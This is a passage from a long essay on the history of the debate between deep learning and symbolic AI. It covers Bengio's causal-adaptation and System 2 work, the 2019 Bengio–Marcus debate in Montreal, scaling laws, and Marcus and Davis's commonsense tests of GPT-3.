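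The gap widens when the variables have more possible values. Let A cause B, with ten values each. P(A) consists of ten probabilities that must add up to 1, so nine of them are free. P(B|A), the probability of B given A, needs nine free numbers for each of the ten values of A, or 90 in all. Either way of splitting up the distribution therefore has 99 free parameters. If only P(A) changes, the model P(A)P(B|A) must relearn 9 of them and can keep the other 90. The model P(B)P(A|B) must relearn all 99, because by Bayes' rule

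P(A|B) = P(B|A) P(A) / P(B),

and both P(A) and P(B) have changed. With N values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1.

The number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to learn, so the model with the right causal direction should adapt faster. Bengio and colleagues also proved that the expected training adjustment is zero for any part of the model that was already correct and describes an unchanged mechanism. They ran the ten-value case 10,000 times with different distributions. The causal model typically adapted faster, and the gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 new examples. With enough new data the two models performed equally well, so only the speed of adaptation indicated the causal direction.

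They then turned the difference in speed into something a network could learn from. The learner has an adjustable number γ, and the function σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 that A causes B. After each change in the data, the learner computes

Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A),

where L is the probability that each model gave to the new examples while it was adapting to them. The learner then adjusts γ by gradient descent, using the gradient σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ). If the A→B model did better, Δ is positive, the gradient is negative, and γ goes up. Starting from even odds, the learner became almost certain of the right answer within 500 such changes. Nobody told it what had changed.

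How well the method works depends heavily on the kind of change. If P(B|A) had changed and P(A) had not, the causal model would have had to relearn almost as many parameters as the other model (90 versus 99). A robot would also have to discover variables like rain and umbrellas for itself from the pixels its camera delivers. Bengio and colleagues tried a very simple version of this, in which they mixed A and B by a rotation and the learner had to find the angle that undid it. The learner succeeded, but they called the work "only a first step". Rosemary Ke and colleagues at Mila soon extended the approach to small networks of several variables. Waiting for models to adapt takes a long time, so by 2022 other researchers were looking for faster methods. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) proposes comparing how well the models predict the changed data, which standard training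 software already measures.

Marcus wrote in *The Next Decade in AI* that he was "quite sympathetic" to the work on causes and modules but doubted that such tools would be enough on their own.

### Kahneman, Hinton and LeCun in New York

On February 9, 2020, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun spoke in New York at the conference of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Bengio gave a revised version of his keynote, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (2020). He began with the No Free Lunch theorem, which Marcus had used against LeCun two years earlier, and agreed that some built-in assumptions were necessary. He preferred general ones, which he thought evolution was more likely to find. He also asked why the brain's short-term memory holds only six or seven items, which seems a strange handicap. He answered that if knowledge is organized as a sparse factor graph, in which each piece involves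 only a few variables, reasoning never needs many at once.

Hinton also wanted more structure in networks. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), he promised to explain the problems with LeCun's convolutional networks and "why they are rubbish". These networks handle an object's movement across the image well but its rotation poorly. Hinton's alternative was the capsule, a group of units that represents a familiar shape and records its position relative to the camera as a matrix. A change of viewpoint then becomes a simple multiplication.

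LeCun blamed most of deep learning's reported limits on supervised learning, as he had in 2018. He conceded that his alternative, predicting missing parts of the input, worked much better for text than for video. A network can give a probability to every word in the dictionary but not to every possible next frame, so for video it outputs a blurry average. Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020) reports that he named reasoning as another open problem and thought nobody had a good way to make it compatible with learning by gradient descent. When someone asked how the three got on with colleagues who used more traditional methods, Hinton proposed forgetting the past. He said that all the field had really discovered was gradient descent in very large networks, and that researchers should "see if we can learn to do reasoning like that".

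LeCun also defined deep learning as assembling modules with adjustable parameters into a computation graph, which may change as it runs, and training it with a gradient-based method. This definition covers some of what Marcus was asking for. It also covers Evans and Grefenstette's system, which Marcus had praised as a hybrid, because it learned by adjusting weights.

Kahneman joined the three at the same conference for a conversation moderated by Francesca Rossi of IBM. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, report that Kahneman said he had not coined "System 1" and "System 2" and preferred to speak of implicit and explicit thinking. Bengio's slides called System 1 non-linguistic, but Kahneman said that "System 1 certainly knows language". He also said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols", which was closer to Marcus's view.

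D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who advocate hybrid systems, saw in the session "a clear convergence" towards combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning. Hinton's remarks on the panel do not fit that description, and neither does Bengio's answer to a question about the value of compact equations such as F = ma. He replied that they must have come out of someone's brain. If a neural network can produce symbols, their usefulness does not prove that designers have to build them in. Kahneman was also talking about how people think, and he left open where a machine's symbols should come from.

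He distanced himself further that December, at a second Montreal debate. The program, *AI Debate 2* (2020), lists his remarks as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) records him saying there that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been". His point about language has held up better than Bengio's table. Over the next few years, language models became fluent well before they could reason reliably, which is easier to understand if fluency belongs to fast thinking.

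### What became of the program

In late 2020, Anirudh Goyal and Bengio combined these ideas in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some solutions over others. Goyal and Bengio restricted the claim about sparse factor graphs to variables that people can easily describe in words, and suggested that evolution might have enforced the sparsity by keeping working memory small.

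Work on the modules continued with *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which arranges them in layers that exchange information in both directions. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021), the modules adapt quickly to a new task while the attention that selects them changes slowly. In a July 2021 lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio said that models still generalized poorly when the data changed, and that people did "a lot better".

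By then most of the field was scaling up transformers, which had used attention throughout since before Bengio's keynote. Many large models in 2026 also activate only some of their subnetworks for each word. This design, called a mixture of experts, goes back to 1991, and its subnetworks do not carry separate states forward as Goyal and colleagues' modules did. The small conscious state and the causal training signal never became standard parts of large models. Slow, sequential reasoning arrived mainly with reasoning models. Bengio was therefore right that deep learning could acquire something like System 2 without classical symbols, but much of it did not require the new components he proposed.

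A reasoning model's written steps loosely resemble the thoughts described in Bengio's 2017 paper, which he expected to translate easily into sentences. But a transformer can also use its internal states from earlier steps, which hold far more information than the words, so the text is not a bottleneck in his sense.

In 2021 Bengio and his colleagues introduced generative flow networks, which learn to propose many different candidates, such as molecules, with probability proportional to how good each one is. They later used these networks to sample possible causal graphs, continuing his interest in causes and uncertainty. From 2023 he worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI. He signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later chaired the International AI Safety Report. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying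 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The system is meant to be capable without being an agent, whereas in 2019 he had listed the perspective of an agent, acting in the world and seeking knowledge, among the things deep learning was missing.

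## The Montreal debate of December 2019

Bengio and Marcus debated for two hours at Mila on the evening of Monday, December 23, 2019, and the organizers streamed the event online. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI, which organized the event, moderated. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that each man gave a short presentation, then they talked to each other and took questions from the audience.

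According to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus later described the question as whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach AGI. He and Bengio both thought they were not, and Bengio had said so at NeurIPS twelve days earlier. Nobody on the stage, then, represented the scaling camp. Smith saw common ground between the two men on hybrid systems, and differences over terminology and the history of the various methods. They had quarreled on Twitter for a year, but *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* called their conversation "remarkably civil".

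### The two opening cases

Both speakers assigned reading, which the organizers listed on their page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Bengio chose his NeurIPS keynote and the papers behind it, on attention, modularity and causality. He also chose a 2018 paper on BabyAI, a simple grid world in which a program learns to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a box. Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert, Bengio and their colleagues had found that deep learning needed far too many examples to learn even this small language, which supported one of Marcus's main complaints.

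Marcus listed his 1998 paper on copying and his 1999 experiment with infants. He also listed chapters of *The Algebraic Mind*, which MIT Press made free for the occasion, and of *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. He made his fullest case two months after the debate in *The Next Decade in AI*, where he also returned to several of Bengio's remarks.

Marcus wanted what he called robust AI, which could be relied on to apply its knowledge to many kinds of problem, as an ordinary adult does. He called existing systems "pointillistic" because they handled some cases and failed on others that looked much the same. His main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. He gave it the beginnings of short stories to complete. In one, the narrator had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2's continuation said they were "at my mom's house".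 In another, two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, and the continuation gave the total as seventeen.

In both cases GPT-2 produced the right kind of answer, a place or a number, but failed to track the facts. Marcus said this was because it had no cognitive model, meaning an internal record of which things exist, what they are like and how they change. A video game keeps and updates such a record of each character's location, health and possessions. Marcus thought intelligent systems had to do something similar with whatever they read or saw.

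Marcus doubted that more text would help. Google had just announced Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, and in one conversation it named the same heavy metal band as both its favorite and its least favorite. He wrote that expecting cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". He instead recommended a hybrid design, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, tools for reasoning with it, and cognitive models to reason about.

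CYC, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984, had spent thousands of person-years writing common sense in formal logic. It could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus conceded that the payoff had not been compelling and that most people who knew of CYC regarded it as a failure.

Marcus was right about GPT-2 but wrong about the models that followed it. Language models in 2026 easily keep track of the frogs and dry cleaning in his examples. Much of the improvement came from training on more text, and some came from reinforcement learning.

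### Generalizing beyond the training data

The two men disagreed least about the problem itself, since Bengio had made networks' weakness outside their training data central to his keynote.

Marcus called symbolic operations over variables the only known solution, though a partial one. He pointed to Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that takes a few examples of what a user wants done to a column of data and searches for a short program that does it. Because the result is a program, it can work on entries unlike any of the examples. Flash Fill also shows that a symbolic system can learn, which people on both sides tended to forget.

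Bengio's solution was the kind of attention he had described in his NeurIPS keynote. By Marcus's account, Bengio talked in the debate about techniques that could pass variables by name, the same indirection he had discussed in the keynote. Marcus considered this standard symbol manipulation and took Bengio's interest in it as a sign that the dispute was easing. Bengio had conceded that a network needs to do something like this, but he still expected it to use learned vectors.

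He kept raising the point about generalization afterwards. AIhub's *IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) reports that he blamed the field's habit of training and testing on data from the same distribution. He wanted a new learning theory that did not assume this, and he thought practitioners should start by acknowledging the problem and monitoring it.

### How much to build in

Marcus and Bengio disagreed more clearly about innate structure. Marcus recalls Bengio saying that building in convolution was acceptable because it takes only "three lines of code". Bengio was uneasy about going far beyond that, especially if specifying the additions took more than a few bits of information. A bit represents one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can specify one design out of 1,024.

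Marcus replied that he wouldn't worry so much about the bits. He wrote that more than 90% of the human genome is active in the development of the brain, and that a modest number of genes can specify a complex structure. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell supported him in a comment after the debate. Mitchell agreed that the genome has too little information to fix the position and connections of every neuron. But he said it encodes biochemical rules that reliably produce a brain within certain limits, which he thought left plenty of room for innate knowledge. Marcus added that computer memory now comes in gigabytes, so AI systems have room for even more.

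The remark about memory does not really address Bengio's point. Storing a long list of assumptions takes little memory, but finding the right ones is hard because every extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Twenty bits allow about a million designs, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. This fits Bengio's argument in New York a few weeks later that evolution is more likely to find general assumptions than specific ones. The genome is a better reply, because evolution did find a great deal. Human designers can also write down what they already know without searching for it, though they may be wrong.

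Marcus had in mind something much richer than convolution. In 2017, he, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had worked out a set of logical axioms about containers. One axiom was that two distinct objects cannot overlap in space. Another was that a quantity of liquid can fill a region of any shape, provided it has the right volume. None mentioned kettles, but Marcus hoped that a robot with such axioms could work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only leave through the spout, even if the kettle had an unfamiliar shape. GPT-2, given the start of a sentence about where the water could come out, wrote that it could only come out of "the top half of the kettle".

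Marcus suggested that a few of these axioms could be innate and a system could learn the rest, but he knew of no system able to learn them. Language models have since learned a good deal about kettles without anyone writing axioms for them, which favors Bengio's caution about building in knowledge. But they needed vastly more data than a child does, so their success does not weaken Marcus's argument that innate knowledge makes learning faster.

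### What counts as a hybrid

Accounts of the debate seem to conflict over hybrid systems. Smith reported agreement about them, but Marcus wrote in Noema in 2022 that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". Both accounts can be right if the two men meant different things by combining methods. Bengio wanted to add to deep learning the abilities that classical AI had aimed at, such as reasoning and planning, while Marcus also wanted to add classical AI's symbolic machinery.

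He argued that successful hybrids already existed. Google Search used a database of facts called the Knowledge Graph alongside neural networks. He explained in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020) that the Knowledge Graph helped decide whether a search for "Paris" meant Paris Hilton, Paris, Texas, or Paris, France, while the network did tasks such as finding synonyms. AlphaGo combined networks with tree search and played worse without the search. He also cited the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures and had outperformed the purely neural systems its designers compared it with.

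These examples show that hybrid systems can work, but not that intelligence requires them. Google Search and AlphaGo also perform quite narrow tasks, a criticism Marcus had made of successes that others cited.

Others in deep learning rejected hybrids outright. Hinton had said it would be a "huge mistake" for Europe to invest in them, and compared them to gasoline engines in the age of electric cars. In the same exchange that MIT Technology Review published, Danny Lange, who led AI at the software company Unity, likened symbolic AI to building a mechanical horse instead of inventing the combustion engine. He thought the real difference between him and Marcus was whether engineers give a system its intelligence or the system learns it. Bengio's position was milder, which helps explain why the evening in Montreal was friendly.

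Some systems are hard to classify at all. Logic tensor networks, which Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, take statements written in logic and turn them into part of the training error. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb explain that each statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. In one common logic of this kind, the truth of "if A, then B" is

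min(1, 1 − a + b),

where a and b are the truth values of A and B. Take the rule that every raccoon is a mammal. If a network gives an animal 0.9 for being a raccoon but only 0.6 for being a mammal, the rule has a truth value of 0.7. The missing 0.3 counts as an error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Marcus counted such systems as neurosymbolic because that rule is written by hand and contains a variable that stands for any animal. But the rule takes effect while an otherwise ordinary network is trained by gradient descent, which LeCun used to define deep learning, so no experiment could decide which camp should get the credit.

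### What counts as a symbol

Marcus used the word "symbol" so broadly that, as far as he could tell, every existing AI system had symbols. Even an output unit that stands for a particular word counted as one. He thought deep learning had symbols but lacked operations over variables.

Bengio and his allies used the word "symbol" more narrowly than Marcus did. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the logic-inspired approach to AI as applying "hand-designed rules of inference" to hand-designed symbolic expressions. In this sense, rejecting symbols means rejecting hand-written knowledge. Marcus was defending more than hand-written knowledge, since he expected a system to learn most of what it knew.

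A year after the debate, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb complained that both sides used terms carelessly. They wrote that Hinton seemed to use "symbolic AI" to mean expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that cannot learn, although researchers had been developing symbolic machine learning for decades. They also noted that Pearl, a critic of deep learning, had treated "machine learning" and "deep learning" as the same thing.

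They proposed asking how a system represents things. It can have distributed representations, which Bengio favored, or localist ones, in which each concept has its own identifier, usually a discrete symbol. They thought each had its uses. Once a network has learned f(x) = x, for example, it makes sense to extract the rule and compute it symbolically, because the answer will then be exact for every x. But gradient-based learning works very well on distributed representations. Asking how a system represents things is more useful than asking whether it should have symbols, because researchers can compare the two kinds of representation on a given task.

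Ashok Goel, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, found the labels misleading for another reason. He thought the symbolic school was committed to knowledge and its use in reasoning, and the connectionists to learning associations from data. Neither school, in his view, was committed to symbols or neurons as such. On this description, Bengio's program belonged partly to both schools.

A viewer of the recording ran into the same difficulty in *#AIDebate*, a blog post from January 1, 2020. The viewer noted Marcus's remark, about an hour in, that neural networks and symbolic AI can each do the other's work, and reasonably asked how anyone could then define the difference between them.

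### "The Deep Learning Pivot"

On December 26, three days after the debate, Marcus published a post-mortem called *The Deep Learning Pivot*. He accused Bengio of redefining deep learning to include what its critics had been asking for. Bengio responded the same day. Marcus answered on December 27, Bengio posted a definition of deep learning, and Marcus published another essay, on terminology, on January 1. By then the technology site ZDNet had run an article headlined "What's in a name? The 'deep learning' debate".

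Marcus had some grounds for the charge. He had built much of his case on the multilayer perceptron. As he pointed out in *The Next Decade in AI*, a recent textbook called it the quintessential example of deep learning, and Bengio had written that textbook with Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville in 2016. Critics who focused on the multilayer perceptron were therefore not inventing a target. However, the book presents it only as an example, and also covers recurrent networks, attention and networks with an explicit memory.

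Bengio's position at the December 2019 debate seems to have developed over several years rather than changed suddenly. He had been working on attention since 2014 and had published "The Consciousness Prior" in 2017. A year before the debate, Marcus himself had described Bengio in Nautilus as playing down deep learning and emphasizing the problems it had not solved.

LeCun had also defined deep learning broadly for some time. Louppe (2021), in *LEGO® Deep Learning*, quotes a 2018 description by LeCun that is almost the same as the definition he gave in New York seven weeks after the debate. In it, LeCun added that more and more people were defining their networks with loops and conditionals, which Marcus counts among the basic operations of symbol manipulation. By Marcus's definition, LeCun was already including symbolic operations in deep learning nearly two years before the supposed pivot.

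The context of LeCun's description, however, helps Marcus's case. LeCun was proposing to replace the name "deep learning" with "differentiable programming", so he too had noticed that the field was outgrowing its name. "Deep learning" stayed in use and came to cover more.

Bengio gave his clearest answer after the debate, in an exchange with Marcus that Marcus quotes. He had adopted one of the goals of classical AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), but not its methods. He bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people may perform, but on a "substrate very different from GOFAI".

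Bengio expected his approach to have an advantage in search. A classical program that reasons with rules has to choose which one to apply at each step. If ten rules could apply at every step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. Bengio thought deep learning could avoid this problem, as well as learn from data and handle uncertainty. Marcus accepted that constraining symbolic search was difficult, but knew of no proof that it couldn't be done. AlphaGo partly supports both views, since its networks narrowed the search to promising moves but it still had to search.

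Marcus's stronger complaint was that the term "deep learning" now excluded so little. In the exchange with Lange, he recalled Bengio saying in Montreal that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Yet Lange, who was also defending deep learning, had just objected to symbolic AI because it tried to imitate the brain. Marcus titled his reply of December 27 *A research program is not a set of techniques*. People can test a set of techniques to find out what it cannot do, but a research program can include whatever its members invent next, so a failure of today's networks is weak evidence of its limits. Marcus usually meant the techniques when he said that deep learning could not do something, while Bengio usually meant the program when he defended it.

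Marcus's own terms had a similar weakness. He wrote that if a successful neural network had parts that corresponded to symbol manipulation, this would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, whatever its designers had intended. He did at least say that a successful system with no such parts would count as a defeat.

After the debate, a young researcher at a prominent deep learning lab wrote privately to Marcus. The researcher had wanted to write about symbolic AI for two years, but had held back each time for fear of hurting their future career. This is weak evidence about a whole field, since it is one anonymous letter reported by Marcus, whom it flatters. Still, remarks like Hinton's would have given a student some reason to worry.

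### Two bets without a deadline

Bengio bet that deep learning would achieve something like symbolic computation by other means. Marcus made what he called a "strong bet" that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and performing operations over them. Neither man made a forecast with a date and a test that would settle it.

Bengio and Marcus could both be right if a network learned to bind variables using vectors and attention. The 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues and by Li and Webb point towards this outcome, at least for binding. Marcus's test requires researchers to look inside a network and compare its parts with those of a symbolic system, and in 2019 they had few good ways to do this.

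Marcus came closest to setting a deadline when he predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without symbol manipulation. He did not specify how many years or people. By 2026, models routinely wrote and ran programs to solve problems. Marcus could count this in his favor, but the models had learned to write those programs by training on text.

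## GPT-3 and the case for scaling, 2020 and 2021

Neither speaker in the Montreal debate had argued that larger networks and more data would be enough. Five months later, in May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 gave the scaling camp much better evidence than before. Over the next few years, Marcus argued more with people who wanted bigger networks than with those who wanted new kinds.

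### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The scaling camp's favorite essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), came out a year before GPT-3 and argued from the history of AI. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge.

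Sutton thought researchers kept repeating the mistake because they plan one project at a time. Over a few years computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over longer periods computing gets exponentially cheaper, and methods that can use more of it work better. He named two such methods, search and learning. He also wanted designers to stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build in only methods for discovering them. The list Marcus took to his debate with LeCun had included objects, places and a kind of symmetry.

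Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends search, one of the oldest techniques of classical AI, as well as learning. It does not claim that bigger neural networks are enough, and it never mentions language models, which Sutton criticized in 2025.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that researchers still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the work. Engineers had designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in an image, and they still had to choose a suitable network and training method for most problems. He also discussed a network that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a few pieces of tape. People know that stop signs are red, and they can judge an object's real color in different kinds of light. The network could not, and Brooks thought that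 collecting enough labeled images to teach it would also build in knowledge.

His other objections were about hardware, energy and money. Chip progress was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, which he called unsustainable. He was right about who could afford it, but those companies kept spending. His point about ingenuity has held up better, since people designed the transformer. Sutton could answer that the transformer has very little knowledge of any particular subject built in, which is why the same design works for text, images and sound.

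### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton gave no numbers. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published some, which they called scaling laws. They measured a language model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 2.30 for one tenth. Averaged over a large amount of text, and provided the model had enough data and training, the loss followed

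L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Multiplying N by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%. A hundred times the parameters cuts it by 30%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power. They also found that the shape of the network, such as its depth, made little difference within a wide range. This was discouraging for anyone who expected progress to come mainly from better designs.

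GPT-3 continued the trend. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known essay in favor of scaling, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen used OpenAI's formula to estimate GPT-3's loss as 1.73, and said this was half of GPT-2's loss of 3.3. However, the GPT-2 figure is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the GPT-3 figure uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

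He then extended the curve to a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, which gave a predicted loss of about 1.24. He said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do.

The formula does not settle that question, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 100%. Its loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0, but its average loss drops by less than 0.000005. Gwern's example was the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but he estimated that always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

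Test scoring can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly while particular abilities appear at very different times.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

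Gwern was most impressed that GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt. A user could describe the task or give a few examples, and the model would often do it correctly without any change to its weights. It could also use new words defined in the prompt, although Marcus had said in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for doing so.

OpenAI tested this with arithmetic, using 2,000 random problems of each type. Its researchers put some solved problems in the prompt and then asked GPT-3 to solve a new one.

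| Length of numbers | Addition correct | Subtraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% | 99% |
| Three digits | 80% | 94% |
| Four digits | 26% | 27% |
| Five digits | 9% | 10% |

A model with 13 billion parameters got even the two-digit problems right about half the time. The scaling camp could point to the jump in accuracy from this model to GPT-3. They could also point to OpenAI's search of the training text, which found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, so GPT-3 could not have memorized most of the answers. Many of its wrong answers were missing a carry, which suggests that it was attempting a calculation.

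Gwern argued that a text predictor would at first memorize sums, because it could store tens of thousands of them in the space needed for a general method of addition. But the web contains far too many sums to memorize, so with enough data and training, the predictor would learn the general method as a more efficient way to predict them.

The table also supports Marcus's view. A program that has the rule for addition does not become less accurate as the numbers get longer, but GPT-3's results look more like those of the learned system he had described, which could add up a row of ones only as far as seven. He and Davis wrote that GPT-3 "might get your math problem right, but it might not".

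GPT-3 receives text as tokens, and some of the errors came from how numbers were split into them. A number like 70710 might be one token or several, depending on the context. Commas break long numbers into groups of at most three digits, which are tokenized more consistently. Gwern reports that Matt Brockman, another user, tested thousands of problems and found that accuracy rose several-fold when he added commas. The input's encoding made a large difference, as it had with Marcus's binary numbers.

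But commas did not make GPT-3 reliable, and Gwern also described a failure that fits Marcus's view. He tested GPT-3 on parity, which is whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s. However many examples he added, GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities. Parity is a very simple rule over variables, and GPT-3 showed no sign of learning it from the prompt. The arithmetic results suggest that GPT-3 had learned something more general than a list of sums but less general than addition.

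### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, which he attributed to OpenAI, researchers only need a design that works at any size. They can then train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, each part of an intelligent system can be scaled up, but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one.

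Gwern's main argument for the strong version was that to predict text as well as a person, a model would have to learn causes, logic and people's motives, because the text depends on them. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7, and Gwern argued that the remaining difference consists of whatever the model still fails to understand, such as that ice cream in a freezer does not melt.

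This is a good argument that a perfect predictor of human writing would have to reason, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Gwern said the argument had never convinced him before. Training might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have stopped improving once they had learned the surface of language. The results changed his mind. Hinton, whom he quotes, joked that GPT-3's performance suggested the answer to "life, the universe and everything" was just 4.398 trillion parameters. That is about 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novel.

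Others accepted that the loss would keep falling but doubted that much reasoning would follow. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would remain weak at the reasoning itself, and that "little will come of it". This was clearly wrong by 2026, when models were proving new theorems. But reinforcement learning had contributed a good deal to that success, so it does not show that predicting text was enough.

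Gwern's forecast about the industry was too cautious. He thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. In October 2020 he noted that nobody else had trained a model even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Several companies did so over the next two years. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he wrote that the hypothesis had held up.

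### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Marcus and Davis assessed GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published on August 22, 2020. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Each prompt was the beginning of a short story that GPT-3 had to continue. In one, "you" pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, about a lawyer whose suit pants were stained, GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 also failed the question about clothes at the dry cleaner's that Marcus had given to GPT-2.

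Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world. They thought more data had made it more fluent but not more trustworthy.

The full results were less one-sided than the article. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They kept only the tests that the game got wrong and did not record how many they discarded. The list also includes near-duplicates, because Summers-Stay reran some tests to correct typos in the prompts. He ran most prompts at two settings, one that made GPT-3 always choose the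 most likely continuation and one that allowed some randomness.

GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the settings. One prompt asked how to get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow. At the first setting, GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half and remove the top half. At the second, it gave the sensible answer of taking the table apart. In another prompt, someone drank cranberry juice with bleach in it. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital at the first setting, and that the juice "tastes OK" at the second.

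Gwern replied that the testers had not tried hard enough. He argued that a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was poor, whereas a good answer proves that the model has the relevant knowledge. So the question was "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works". He also thought AI Dungeon was a poor way to test GPT-3, since the game's developers had trained its model further on adventure stories, and he pointed out that GPT-3 itself solved about half of the cases that the game had failed.

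His point that a model will treat details as relevant, because writers seldom mention them for no reason, applies especially well to the grape juice story. A story that mentions an accidental ingredient and a character who cannot smell it is likely to end badly, so "You are now dead" may be a reasonable guess about how it continues, even from a model that has the right information about grape juice.

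Another user tried GPT-3 on some of the questions that GPT-2 had failed. The prompt, included in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, introduces a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 answered all of the questions well. The user reports regenerating one answer because the program had frozen.

Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. Their article includes a longer version of the grape juice question, in which they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and asked GPT-3 to choose. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and that only someone who already knows the answer can keep changing the prompt until GPT-3 gives it. With two options, a guess would also have been right half the time.

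Gwern wanted to know what GPT-3 had learned, which is most fairly tested with the best prompt, while Marcus and Davis wanted to know whether people could rely on it, which depends on how it responds to ordinary prompts. Their tests are good evidence that people could not rely on GPT-3 in 2020, but poor evidence that it had learned nothing about the world. When they repeated 80 of the tests on a newer version in June 2022, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50% (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*). By then other people were betting on how long such errors would last.

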